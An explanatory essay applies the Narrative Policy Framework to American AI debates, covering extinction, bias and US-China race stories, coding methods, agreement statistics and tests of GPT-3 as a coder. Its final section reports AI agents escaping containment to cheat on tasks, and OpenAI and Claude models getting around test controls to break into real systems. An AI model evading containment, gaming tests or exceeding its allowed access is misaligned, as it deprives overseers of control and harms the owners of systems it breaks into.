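# Heroes, villains and victims in public stories about AI extinction risk, algorithmic bias and the race with China

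## What does it mean to say that an argument about AI has heroes, villains and victims?

The Narrative Policy Framework (NPF) is a theory and a set of coding methods that political scientists use to study the stories people tell in policy debates. Researchers read speeches, news articles or tweets and record who is presented as the victim of a problem, the villain who causes it and the hero who can fix it. They then look for effects on opinion and policy. They have done this for gun control, fracking, nuclear power and Covid-19. The method suits arguments about artificial intelligence because many of them have all three characters. Three such stories recur in American debate.

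In the extinction story, advanced AI may escape human control and kill or disempower humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, tell this story about superintelligence, AI that is far better than humans at every mental task. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, they write that if any group builds one with anything like today's methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." The victim is all of humanity. In its description of the book, the publisher blames technology executives who "throw caution to the wind". Yudkowsky and Soares look to governments for rescue. On the book's website, under the heading *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, they write that far more officials in the United States and abroad must get involved.

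In the bias story, AI systems now in use treat particular groups unfairly. Detroit police ran a blurry still from a watch shop's surveillance footage through face recognition software, which wrongly matched it to Robert Williams, a Black man from the suburbs. Officers arrested Williams at home in front of his wife and daughters, as the digital rights group EFF recounts. He sued, and the case was settled in June 2024. The American Civil Liberties Union, one of the two organizations that announced the settlement, presents the harm as one to a group as well as to one man. Its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) describes wrongful arrests "especially of Black people, who are at greater risk of misidentification". In this story, the blame falls on flawed software and on the police who trusted it. The lawyers provide a remedy, reported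 by Fortune (2024), that bars Detroit police from arresting anyone on a face recognition result alone.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a bad check after another false face recognition match. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective go ahead, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio accuses the detective of failing to verify the match. That accusation has a victim and a villain, but it is about one officer's alleged carelessness. It becomes a story about bias only if the teller adds that the software fails some groups more than others.

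In the race story, the United States and China compete for control of AI, and losing would be disastrous. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* begins, "America is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarizes it as a plan for supremacy over China. The potential victims are the American people, who stand to lose their security and prosperity. President Trump warns of "global competitors" racing to exploit the technology in a preamble quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*. The hero is his administration. The story also has a domestic villain. In the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), Trump claims to have undone "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". An official who restrains AI companies can therefore be the hero of the extinction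 story and a villain of the race story for doing much the same thing.

### Where the framework came from

The Narrative Policy Framework (NPF) grew out of a dispute over method. In 1999 the political scientist Paul Sabatier published *Theories of the Policy Process*, a collection of the leading theories of how governments make policy. In a journal symposium the following March, critics complained that it had excluded an entire school of thought. *The Narrative Policy Framework*, by Shanahan, Jones and colleagues, describes two camps that had formed by 2000. Interpretive scholars, or postpositivists, studied policy through the meanings and stories that people attach to it, and regarded each story as unique to its context. Positivists, including Sabatier, wanted clear concepts, causal claims and predictions that evidence could prove wrong.

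The framework's founders took their subject, narrative, from interpretive scholars but studied it with positivist methods. In *The Portneuf School of Narrative*, Mark McBeth recalls that in the 1990s talk of narrative "was everywhere in academia", and he especially credits an article by Marie Danziger and Deborah Stone's book *Policy Paradox*. The NPF still uses Stone's types of plot and blame. Michael Jones and McBeth named the framework in 2010, in an article with the subtitle "Clear Enough to Be Wrong?". The subtitle reflects the founders' view that if stories matter to policy, researchers should be able to measure how much, and to find out if they don't matter at all.

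The founders of the Narrative Policy Framework (NPF) called it a bridge between positivist and postpositivist research. In a 2013 textbook, Smith and Larimer questioned whether postpositivist theory could work with positivist methods, but by 2015 they were praising the range of techniques NPF scholars used. Jones and Radaelli (2015), in *The narrative policy framework*, went through the disagreements one by one and found the framework largely compatible with interpretive work, though major differences remained over what counts as knowledge. The interpretive objection has force because a story's meaning shifts with who tells it, where and to whom, and counting villains loses much of that meaning. The founders concede this and claim only to have reduced the problem.

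### What makes a text a policy narrative

Jones, McBeth and Shanahan (2022), in *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework*, describe four elements that researchers most often look for.

- The setting is the background that the narrator treats as relevant: laws, geography, economic conditions, evidence. Some of it everyone takes for granted, and some of it becomes the thing people fight over. In the Williams case it includes the rules for obtaining an arrest warrant.
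- The characters are victims, who suffer or may suffer the harm; villains, who are responsible for it; and heroes, who relieve it or promise to.
- The plot connects the characters to one another and to the setting, often with a beginning, a middle and an end.
- The moral is the point of the story, usually a policy solution or a call to action.

A text need not have all four elements to be a policy narrative. The founders' minimal definition requires at least one character and some reference to a public policy. The line about everyone on Earth dying has many characters but, read alone, mentions no policy. It becomes a policy narrative once the authors call on governments to act. Because the minimal definition is easy to meet, many researchers also score "narrativity" by counting the elements in a text to measure how much of a story it tells. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that other scholars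 define narrative differently and ask only that each study state its definition.

Characters need not be people. In *Discourse Network Analysis of Nuclear Narratives*, Gupta, Ripberger, Fox and colleagues (2022) gave their coders a list of possible heroes and villains on Twitter that included carbon emissions, earthquakes, small reactors and, under "technology", AI. A villain doesn't have to intend harm either. A story can explain a harm as intended, inadvertent, accidental or mechanical, four causal mechanisms that the NPF borrows from Stone. An executive who carelessly builds a dangerous system is still a villain in the technical sense, and so is the software that picked out Williams, if the narrator holds it responsible.

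Some studies add other roles, such as allies, opponents and beneficiaries. Researchers' coding practices determine how they assign roles to actors and how they calculate whether a narrator dwells more on enemies (the "devil shift") or on its own side's heroics (the "angel shift").

### Five assumptions and three levels

The NPF's founders set out five assumptions, which they admit researchers rarely test. One is that reality exists independently of what people think of it, but the meaning people give it is what matters for policy. Another, which they call bounded relativity, is that these meanings vary within limits and in patterns. For example, a neutral account of Covid-19 vaccines in late 2020 would have struck American conservatives and liberals in predictably different ways, because each group brought its existing beliefs to it. The founders also assume that stories share a structure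 across topics, which justifies comparing the number of villains in one debate with the number in another.

The framework's most important assumption is called *homo narrans*, the storytelling human. It builds on psychological research, including findings that people react to something as good or bad a fraction of a second before they think about it. In the earlier chapter by Shanahan and colleagues, narrative has "a central role" in how individuals process information, communicate and reason. By 2022, Jones and colleagues were making the much stronger claim that narrative is "the primary means" by which people do so. A researcher who starts from that claim cannot then cite the framework as evidence that stories sway people, because only experiments and records of actual decisions can show that.

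The remaining assumption is that policy narratives work on three levels at once:

| Level | Whose stories | Typical evidence | A question about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Individuals | Survey experiments, interviews | Does reading the extinction story change what a voter wants? |
| Meso | Groups and coalitions | Coded speeches, websites, tweets | Whom do civil rights groups blame for biased software? |
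| Macro | Institutions and cultures | Archives, historical case studies | Why does one country treat AI as a contest and another as a public service? |

Evidence from one level does not transfer to another. A story that persuades people in an experiment may never reach a legislature, and coalitions may repeat a story for years without changing voters' minds. Research on AI covers some levels more than others and often falls outside the NPF itself. For instance, *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence* (Guenduez and Mettler, 2023) found six common narratives in the national AI policies of 33 countries. It used software that groups words by how they occur together, followed by a close reading of the texts.

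### Narratives, frames, metaphors and imaginaries

Studies of AI debates use four overlapping terms, not always carefully. The opening of the White House plan can illustrate all four.

A frame emphasizes one aspect of an issue, such as competition or ethics, and leaves others in the background. Calling AI a matter of dominance is one way of framing it. A frame doesn't need characters. *Method, Mind, and Morality*, a study from August 2026, reports frames that software extracted from news and Twitter, including European law and smart home devices. The smart home frame, for example, has no particular hero.

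An actor's role in a story tends to change with how the issue is framed. Wolton, Crow and Heikkila (2022), in *Stepping Forward*, give the example of the Environmental Protection Agency, which is likely to be the hero when the subject is pollution and may be the villain when the subject is the economy, even though it is regulating in both cases. In their automated coding of 5,708 state and local news articles on fracking, actors' roles and the proposed solutions differed significantly from frame to frame.

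But a frame alone can mislead readers about a writer's message. Otmakhova and Frermann (2025), in *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, discuss an article whose topic is climate change harming animals. The writer's message is that the animals are fine and that climate scientists are misleading the public. Readers can tell this only from the characters, because the topic would lead them to expect the animals to be victims.

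The word "race" is a metaphor. It describes something abstract through something concrete, which emphasizes some features and hides others. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026; Daniel, not Deborah) sorted 685 metaphors from a linguistic database into 49 types and examined two closely, race and war. A race suggests speed, rules and a finish line, while war suggests an enemy and a fight that only one side can win. An arms race combines the two. The war metaphor makes the opponent a villain, which the race metaphor does not do by itself. Stone argues from the logic of the metaphors that talk of a race may encourage rushed decisions and talk of war may polarize debate, but the paper does not test these claims on AI policy. Stone uses "narrative frames" to mean types of metaphor, while Otmakhova and Frermann use the same phrase for frames that have characters.

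Finally, the plan draws on what scholars of science and technology call a sociotechnical imaginary when it promises that winning will bring "a new era of human flourishing". Sheila Jasanoff defines these imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". *Shaping the future*, by Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, explains that the idea originally concerned how nations see themselves in their scientific projects, when it was introduced in 2009, and that Jasanoff broadened it in 2015. It also covers feared futures, and CASTAC (2024), an anthropology blog, quotes a version that includes "resistance against the undesirable". An imaginary belongs more to a society or an institution than to a text. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes imaginaries as less explicit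 and less tied to single issues than frames, and often associated with the use of state power.

In practice the terms overlap. For example, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, introduce imaginaries as "rhetorical frames" and call the camps they study "narrative groups". They compare one manifesto from each of three camps: those who warn of extinction, those who want AI development to go faster, and critics of AI's present harms. They ask who wins and who loses in each vision, which comes close to looking for characters. In the manifesto for speed, by the investor Marc Andreessen, they find that the enemy is a future of stagnation, fear and regulatory overreach. One text per camp can illustrate a vision, but it is far too little to measure how common that vision is. The three imaginaries also can't be added to Guenduez and Mettler's six narratives, because the two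 studies counted different things.

### A story can have a villain and be true

In the NPF, saying that a story has a villain does not imply that the story is made up. The framework's founders assume a reality independent of perception, and Shanahan, McBeth and Jones (2022), in *Innovations and Future Directions for the Narrative Policy Framework*, repeat an earlier commitment to "science and evidence over falsehoods". A coder who lists humanity as the victim has recorded what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote. Coding cannot settle whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, because that depends on how such a system would behave.

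Some stories clearly assign these roles accurately. Williams did not commit the theft, and prosecutors dropped the charges against Osorio after he showed that he was not at the bank. But even the Williams story combines several claims that need different evidence, and some could be true while others are false. It is a fact that police in Detroit arrested the wrong man. The claim that the software misidentifies Black people more often is statistical, and one arrest cannot establish it. The claim that the police deserve more of the blame than the software's makers is a moral judgment, and the claim that the new rules will prevent further wrongful arrests is a prediction.

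The same caution applies to motives. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, the ACLU considers police use of face recognition "deeply problematic" in any form, and the White House wants support for its own program. All of them have reason to tell their story whether or not it is true. That is a good reason to check the evidence and to discount any part that rests on the narrator's word alone. But neither a narrator's motives nor their sincerity can show whether a story is true. Williams was innocent whatever the ACLU hoped to gain from his case.

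Researchers sometimes make claims about AI that an analysis of stories can't support. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude by arguing against "speculative dogmatism". Their close reading of three manifestos supports the view that some writers present the future of AI as already fixed, but it can't show whether the danger those writers describe is speculative, which depends on facts about AI.

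## How do researchers code the characters in a text, and how reliable is the result?

Coding a text means reading it with a fixed list of questions and recording the answers in countable categories. In a typical Narrative Policy Framework (NPF) study, researchers choose the texts, decide how to divide them, write a codebook and have at least two people apply it separately. The researchers check how often the coders agreed before counting heroes and villains. A poor choice at any step can make the counts nearly meaningless, even if they look precise.

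*Sanctuary Cities, Focusing Events, and the Solidarity Shift* (Smith-Walter, Fritz and O'Doherty, 2022) describes its steps in enough detail for a reader to check them. It compares the stories that supporters and opponents tell about sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with federal deportation efforts. A study of AI would follow the same steps.

### Choosing the texts and dividing them up

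Smith-Walter and colleagues searched the *New York Times* and the *Boston Globe* for articles about sanctuary cities from 2010 to 2017. They listed the organizations that the articles mentioned on either side and dropped those without websites. They then searched the remaining sites and found 559 documents, of which 282 contained a policy narrative, used the word "sanctuary" and fell within the right years. From these they drew 164 at random. Sixty-four supported sanctuary policies, 66 opposed them and 31 took no clear side. The coders could not agree about the other three.

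Random sampling prevents researchers from picking the most colorful documents, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative pool. All 66 opposing narratives came from one organization, the Center for Immigration Studies, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Some of the differences they found between the two sides may therefore be peculiar to that think tank. A study of AI that took all its extinction stories from one institute's website would have the same problem.

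Researchers must also decide whether to treat a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a tweet as one unit. Smith-Walter and colleagues recorded which characters appeared in each whole document, so a villain who appears once counts as much as a villain on every page. Otmakhova and Frermann, who coded 100 American news articles about climate change, allowed at most one main hero, one main villain and one main victim per article. Their rule keeps minor characters from obscuring the major ones, but it leaves the minor characters out of the data.

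### Writing the codebook

Coders follow a written codebook, which contains a definition of each role, a list of the actors who might fill it and rules for doubtful cases. Researchers usually take the roles from the NPF and add actors as they read. The codebook for the sanctuary study listed more than fifty possible characters, including Congress, taxpayers, "American values" and technology.

Otmakhova and Frermann show why it is useful to ask coders small questions. Their coders identified the main characters, then used the headline and the share of text given to each role to decide which character the article focused on. An article that praises activists for opposing the government and one that attacks the government for ignoring activists can have the same hero and villain, but the first is a "heroic" story and the second a "blaming" one. The coders also recorded whether the characters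 were making the problem worse or helping to solve it, and the article's attitude to outside control and group loyalty. The researchers then used these answers to work out which of 16 known climate narratives the article told.

When coders instead chose one of the 16 narratives directly from a description, they agreed only 37% of the time. Building the labels from the smaller answers raised agreement to 63% and made the work faster. Deciding in one step whether an article tells "the extinction story" is much like the task that produced 37% agreement.

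### Measuring agreement

The coders work separately, because agreement reached by conferring doesn't show that the coding is reliable. The most obvious measure of agreement, the percentage of answers that match, is misleading when a character is rare, because two coders who almost always answer "no" will agree almost all the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two coders read 100 articles and record whether each one presents an AI company as a villain. Both answer yes for 10 articles and no for 80. They disagree about the other 10, with each coder answering yes for five of them. They agree on 90% of the articles. But each coder said yes only 15 times, and two people who said yes at random at that rate would still agree 74.5% of the time (0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85). Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

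(0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job and also works with more than two coders and with missing answers. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. In the sanctuary study, the coders disagreed only once in 492 decisions about whether veterans were a character, which is 99.8% agreement, yet alpha was just 0.666. The figures fit a case in which both coders saw veterans in one place and only one coder saw them in another. The observed disagreement is then 1/492, or 0.002033. Three of the coders' 984 combined answers were yes, and shuffling those answers at random would produce disagreement of 0.006085. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.002033/0.006085 = 0.666.

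Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, suggested relying on codes that reach 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. In the sanctuary study, alpha was below 0.80 for six of the characters, including Congress, even though the coders agreed on Congress 95.1% of the time. In the climate study, which had four coders, alpha was lowest for villains, the characters that people argue about most, at 0.67, compared with 0.76 for heroes and 0.81 for victims.

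High agreement doesn't show that the coders are right. Two people who follow the same bad rule will make the same mistakes.

### The devil-angel shift, worked through

The best-known NPF score began as a claim about misperception. In 1987 Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin proposed that political opponents see one another as more malicious and more powerful than they really are, and called this the devil shift. NPF researchers later turned it into a score for texts and added its opposite, the angel shift. With H for heroes and V for villains, the formula is:

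(H − V) / (H + V)

The score runs from −1 for a text with villains and no heroes to +1 for a text with heroes and no villains. A text with neither has no score, because the formula would divide by zero.

Researchers have disagreed about which heroes and villains to count. Shanahan and colleagues compare how much narrators present themselves as heroes with how much they present opposing narrators as villains. An influential 2013 article printed the formula for this comparison with an error. Heikkila, Weible and Pierce checked with Shanahan and published a correction in 2014, which counted heroes from the narrator's whole coalition. Smith-Walter and colleagues, who trace this history, count every hero and every villain in the text. Some researchers kept using the 2013 version, and others divided by the total number of characters, including victims.

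The differences are easiest to see in an example. The following passage is invented, and its narrator is a renters' group:

> We warned the city last spring. The company hid the error rates of its tenant-scoring software. Its lobbyists buried the audit bill. Then the company doubled its prices. We found 40 families whom the company had wrongly scored as bad tenants. The company called those families liars. A judge demanded the files, and the company stalled. We will keep fighting until the council bans the software.

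The narrator appears as a hero three times, for warning the city, finding the families and promising to fight on. The company and its lobbyists appear as villains six times. The judge is a hero once, and the families are victims twice.

| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the narrator as hero and of opponents as villains | (3 − 6) / (3 + 6) | −0.33 |
| The same, divided by all mentions of any character | (3 − 6) / 12 | −0.25 |
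| Mentions of all heroes and all villains | (4 − 6) / (4 + 6) | −0.20 |
| Different heroes and villains, however often they appear | (2 − 2) / (2 + 2) | 0 |

The same eight sentences therefore show a clear devil shift or none at all, depending on the rule. Gaps of this size matter because rival groups' scores can differ by just as little. In Merry's 2016 analysis of 10,000 tweets about guns, which Smith-Walter and colleagues summarize, the two opposing organizations' scores were 0.19 apart. Scores from studies that used different rules should not be compared.

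The score also can't show whether anyone has exaggerated, although it was originally meant to. The passage scores −0.33 even if the company really did hide its error rates. Heikkila and colleagues also conceded that the measure may be too blunt, since it records that an opponent is wicked but not whether the opponent is powerful. A later section discusses whether the camps in the AI debate exaggerate one another's malice.

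### Emphasis on victims

The devil-angel formula leaves out victims, so Smith-Walter and colleagues proposed a companion measure, the solidarity shift. With VI for victims, it is:

(VI − (H + V)) / (VI + (H + V))

A text that mentions only victims scores +1, and one that mentions none scores −1. The invented passage mentions victims twice and heroes and villains ten times, so it scores −8/12, or −0.67. It talks about wronged families, but it is mostly about the fight between the group and the company. An older measure, Brewer's "impotent shift", covers only narrators who present themselves as the victim.

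The solidarity shift could be useful for AI, where the bias story has named victims such as Robert Williams and the extinction story has billions of possible ones. But its first published results look wrong. Smith-Walter and colleagues report average scores of 0.506 for supporters of sanctuary cities and 0.609 for opponents, and conclude that opponents put more weight on victims. The character counts in the same chapter suggest the reverse:

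| Average per document | Heroes | Villains | Victims | Solidarity shift from these averages | Solidarity shift reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 2.38 | 2.56 | 4.63 | −0.03 | 0.506 |
| Opponents | 1.83 | 5.14 | 2.44 | −0.48 | 0.609 |

The average of many documents' scores can differ from the score of the average document, but a mean of 0.609 would require victims to make up about 80% of the characters in an opponent's typical document. They make up only about 26% of all the characters that opponents used. The devil-angel scores don't have this problem, since calculating them from the averages gives −0.04 and −0.47, close to the reported −0.08 and −0.50. The formula for the solidarity shift is sound, but the finding about opponents should not be relied on until someone recalculates it.

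### Who is drawn in, and how the harm came about

Coders can also record the scope of conflict, meaning how many people a narrator tries to draw into a dispute, by looking at who loses and who gains in the story. A narrator who says that many people lose while a few gain is trying to widen the conflict, and one who says that many gain while a few lose is trying to contain it. In the invented passage, 40 families have suffered. Adding "any renter could be next" would widen the conflict to everyone who rents. The extinction story has about the widest scope possible, because the harm would reach everyone on Earth.

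Shanahan and colleagues expect narrators who think they are losing to widen a conflict, and those who think they are winning to contain it. The evidence for related predictions about winners and losers is mixed. In a study of fracking policy in four New York counties, Gottlieb and colleagues found that a group's choice of characters did not depend on whether it was winning, and that the side it was on was a better predictor.

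A narrator must also explain how the harm came about. Deborah Stone's four causal mechanisms differ in whether somebody acted on purpose and whether somebody wanted the result. The examples here are invented.

| Mechanism | What the narrator claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Somebody acted on purpose and wanted the result | A bank adjusts its software to turn away applicants from a Black neighborhood |
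| Inadvertent | Somebody acted on purpose but did not foresee the result | The bank trains its software on old lending records and fails to notice that it repeats old discrimination |
| Accidental | Nobody acted on purpose or wanted the result | A storm damages the bank's files, and the software rejects everyone in one district |
| Mechanical | Somebody wanted the result and left machines or obedient people to carry it out | The software applies an executive's rule for years without anyone at the bank looking at a case |

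Whether harm is coded as deliberate or careless affects the moral of the story. A prosecutor looks like the right hero if a bank meant to discriminate, but an auditor may be enough if it was careless. Experiments have produced mixed results on which kind of cause is more persuasive. A story about bison was more convincing with a deliberate villain, while a story about publicly funded election campaigns won more support for them with a mechanical cause.

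### A count of heroes in university AI policies

In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (Missouri Policy Journal, 2026), Taylor Corlee applied the NPF directly to AI, coding 59 public documents about students' use of AI from 12 public universities across the United States. Faculty and administrators as heroes accounted for 26.2% of the character codes, and students as victims for 21.8%. Students also appeared as capable innovators. When AI was a villain, it was usually because people misused it, and seldom because it was harmful in itself.

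Of the plots, 48.6% were about opportunity, 28.6% about crisis and 22.9% about decline. The moral was to regulate AI in 46.4% of cases, to teach responsible use in 39.1% and to ban AI in 14.4%. So the universities mostly told a hopeful story in which staff guide students through a risky change.

Administrators and faculty run the universities that wrote these documents, which partly explains why they are among the heroes. Documents by student unions might well assign the roles differently. The percentages are shares of codes, not of documents, so 26.2% doesn't mean that about a quarter of the documents portrayed a professor as a hero. And 12 universities are too few to represent American higher education, let alone the wider debate about AI.

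### What is hard about texts on AI

Researchers writing a codebook for AI must first decide whether a machine can be a villain, a question raised by Corlee's finding about misuse. The NPF allows it. But "the software rejected her" and "the bank used software to reject her" may describe the same event, and a coder who goes by grammar will code the software as the villain in the first sentence and the bank in the second. A better codebook would have separate entries for the tool and its user, so that researchers could see whether a narrator blames a company, its product or both.

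Stone's mechanisms fit some AI stories badly. In her scheme, a machine carries out somebody's wishes, but in the extinction story it acts against everybody's. A coder who looks at the company that built the system would call the harm inadvertent, while one who treats the system as an actor with its own aims would call it intended. Both answers are defensible, so the codebook has to specify one in advance.

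Coding is also difficult when one actor has two roles. An AI company may warn of catastrophe, promise to prevent it and build the technology it warns about. Corlee's documents present students as both capable and vulnerable. A codebook can allow more than one role for each actor, but the devil-angel formula then doesn't show whether the same actor had both roles. A text that presents one company twice as a hero and twice as a villain scores 0, and so does a text with two actors who are only heroes and two who are only villains.

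Villains are the hardest characters to code when a text implies them without naming them. The opening words of the White House's AI plan describe a race for global dominance and name no opponent. A strict coder would record no villain there, while a coder who has followed the news or read further into the plan would record China. Both practices are defensible, but strict coding will undercount villains in diplomatic or official writing, and looser coding lets coders read their own expectations into the text. A sentence such as "applicants were rejected" creates the same problem, because it has victims but names no culprit. This may partly explain why coders of climate articles agreed less about villains than about victims, although Otmakhova and Frermann did not test that.

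### Coding by computer

Two people can code a few hundred documents by hand, but the debate about AI includes many thousands of articles and posts, so researchers have tried to automate the coding.

The older method uses dictionaries, which are lists of words that stand for a category. For their study of news articles on fracking, Wolton and colleagues built dictionaries for actors, solutions and frames, and discarded texts that were not policy narratives. After refining the dictionaries and coding the remaining texts, they separated the material by frame and assigned each actor a role based on the tone of the sentences in which it appeared. This method handles actors whose roles change between frames, but it is less suited to actors with two roles in the same frame, as AI companies often have. Tone is also an imperfect guide to roles, because sentences about victims tend to be as negative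 as sentences about villains.

A more direct method is to give a language model a text and ask who the villain is. Stammbach, Antoniak and Ash (2022), in *Heroes, Villains, and Victims, and GPT-3*, tried this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model far weaker than today's. They used 66 articles about fracking from a Colorado newspaper. Other researchers had already coded the characters in these articles by hand. They compared GPT-3's answers with those of a dictionary-based program.

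| Role | Cases coded by hand | GPT-3 correct | Dictionary program correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 20 | 50% | 15% |
| Victim | 20 | 90% | 65% |
| Villain | 17 | 47% | 18% |
| All | 57 | 63% | 33% |

GPT-3 did best at identifying victims, because the victim was usually the public. It did worst at identifying villains, and so did the human coders of the climate articles.

The 63% figure overstates the method's accuracy because Stammbach and colleagues scored GPT-3 only where the human coders had found a character. They asked it all three questions about each of the 66 articles, and it always named somebody. Of its 198 answers, 36 matched a character that the human coders had recorded. If every answer given where the coders found no character counts as an error, its accuracy falls to 18%. The researchers acknowledged the problem and suggested letting the model answer "not applicable".

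With the same method, GPT-3 also identified a defensible hero, villain and victim for each of 11 Disney movies, though its training data probably included text about those movies, and their villains are obvious. A smaller version of the model did worse on State of the Union addresses. It often assigned all three roles to one actor, and it listed the leader of the Islamic State as a victim.

GPT-3's scores are too old to show what current models can do. In 2025, Otmakhova and Frermann tested a range of newer models and found that dividing the task into components helped with automatic detection too, though the models still had room to improve. Models have advanced a great deal since then. Researchers still need to check any model against a hand-coded sample that includes texts with no villain. The quality of the human coding limits this check. People reached an alpha of only 0.67 for villains,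 so some of a model's apparent mistakes in identifying them will be cases on which people also disagree.

The companies that make the leading language models are also characters in stories about AI, so a model used to code these stories might assign its maker more favorable roles than a competitor. Researchers could check for this bias by swapping the companies' names in a text and seeing whether the roles change.

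### Does counting characters miss the point?

Interpretive critics object that counting characters loses much of a story's meaning. In the sanctuary debate, for example, researchers would code both a teenager whom an immigrant has injured and an immigrant who fears deportation as "victims", which leaves out what the argument is about. The framework's founders reply that researchers can also study the content of stories, through strategies and beliefs that appear in many debates. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of wind farms in Massachusetts and Montana. The landscapes and people differ, but in both places opponents are likely to argue that local officials should decide, and supporters that the whole nation has a stake. Jones and colleagues add that the framework has since expanded to include approaches that do not claim to be scientific.

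Questions about patterns, such as whether civil rights groups blame companies more often than they blame police, require counting. Counting works less well for a single important text, where a close reader will notice irony, hints and omissions that a codebook doesn't cover. It is sensible to read some of the texts closely before and after coding them, and to distrust a score that a close reading of the same texts contradicts.

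Other critics say that the framework neglects power. Coders can only count published stories, and power includes the ability to keep a story from being told. The sanctuary study, for example, began with organizations that two large newspapers had mentioned and kept only those with websites. Immigrants with no organization to speak for them could therefore appear as characters in other people's stories, but the study did not include stories they told themselves.

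Shanahan, DeLeo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative Power in the Narrative Policy Framework*, accept that power involves things researchers cannot observe. They propose using experiments or matched cases to estimate what would have happened without a given story. They also defend using attention and policy decisions as stand-ins for a story's power. An experiment can show that a story changes minds once people hear it, but it reveals little about who gets heard outside the laboratory. Attention and decisions are closer to what the critics have in mind, but they have many other causes, including money, elections and events. For example, if a legislature passes an AI law after months of stories about deepfakes, it may be responding to the stories or to the deepfakes themselves.

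## Who are the characters in the story that AI could end humanity?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Meta's leaders did not sign.

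The statement is short enough to code phrase by phrase.

| Element | Wording | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | "pandemics and nuclear war" | Dangers that governments already take seriously |
| Victim | "extinction" | Humanity, by implication |
| Villain | "from AI" | None, unless AI itself counts |
| Hero | "mitigating" | None, because the verb has no subject |
| Plot | (none) | At most, a danger that somebody could still reduce |
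| Moral | "a global priority" | Act, but with no particular policy |

Coders could disagree about whether the statement meets the NPF's minimal definition of a policy narrative. A strict coder would reject it because it mentions no person or organization. A looser coder would infer that the extinction is ours, record humanity as the victim and accept "global priority" as a reference to policy. The looser reading is better because everyone understood the signers to mean human extinction, but the statement only barely qualifies. It has no devil-angel score unless the coder decides that "from AI" makes AI a villain, which would give it a score of −1, the strongest possible devil shift.

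The vagueness probably helped the center collect signatures, because people who disagreed about whom to blame could sign the same sentence. The three chief executives would presumably have hesitated to sign one that blamed their companies. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the center said that people find it hard to raise the most severe risks and that it wanted to open up discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the statement.

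In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, calls on "the AI industry and governments around the world" to confront the danger, and notes that countries have cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. A coder will therefore find two heroes if the unit is the whole page, but none if it is only the sentence.

### Four possible villains

Humanity is the victim in every version of the extinction story. The versions differ over who or what is to blame, and the remedy largely depends on that.

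| Villain | Causal mechanism | Usual hero | Usual moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Inadvertent for its makers, intended if the system counts as an actor | Researchers | Technical research |
| Reckless companies | Between intended and inadvertent | Governments, or employees who speak up | Regulation or a pause |
| Competition | Inadvertent, sometimes close to accidental | Whoever can bind all the competitors | Common rules or a treaty |
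| A person who misuses AI | Intended | Governments and companies that control access | A ban on some uses, limits on access |

Most texts combine two or more of these. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on September 23, 2026, Bengio gives the AI systems themselves a large part. He describes how AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, "escaped their individual containment to cheat on assigned tasks". He was referring to events in July, when OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published earlier in September, Bengio attributes such behavior to misalignment, the researchers' term for AI systems acting in ways nobody intended. The moral of this version is to find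 out how to build systems that don't behave this way, and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, for that purpose.

Anthropic's explanations of its incidents show how a narrator can shift blame toward the machine. According to Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, the company disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and called this mainly an operational failure. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. This shift changes the implied remedy from better test procedures to better models, which are much harder to produce.

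Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, blames AI companies. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and explained why in a series of posts on X, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI, a previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

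Coxon accuses the companies of what criminal lawyers call recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk. This doesn't fit any of Stone's four causal mechanisms. The companies don't want the harm, so it isn't intended. An inadvertent harm is unforeseen, but Coxon writes that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". A codebook for AI needs a category for recklessness, because coders who record the harm as inadvertent will leave out Coxon's complaint that the companies know the risk.

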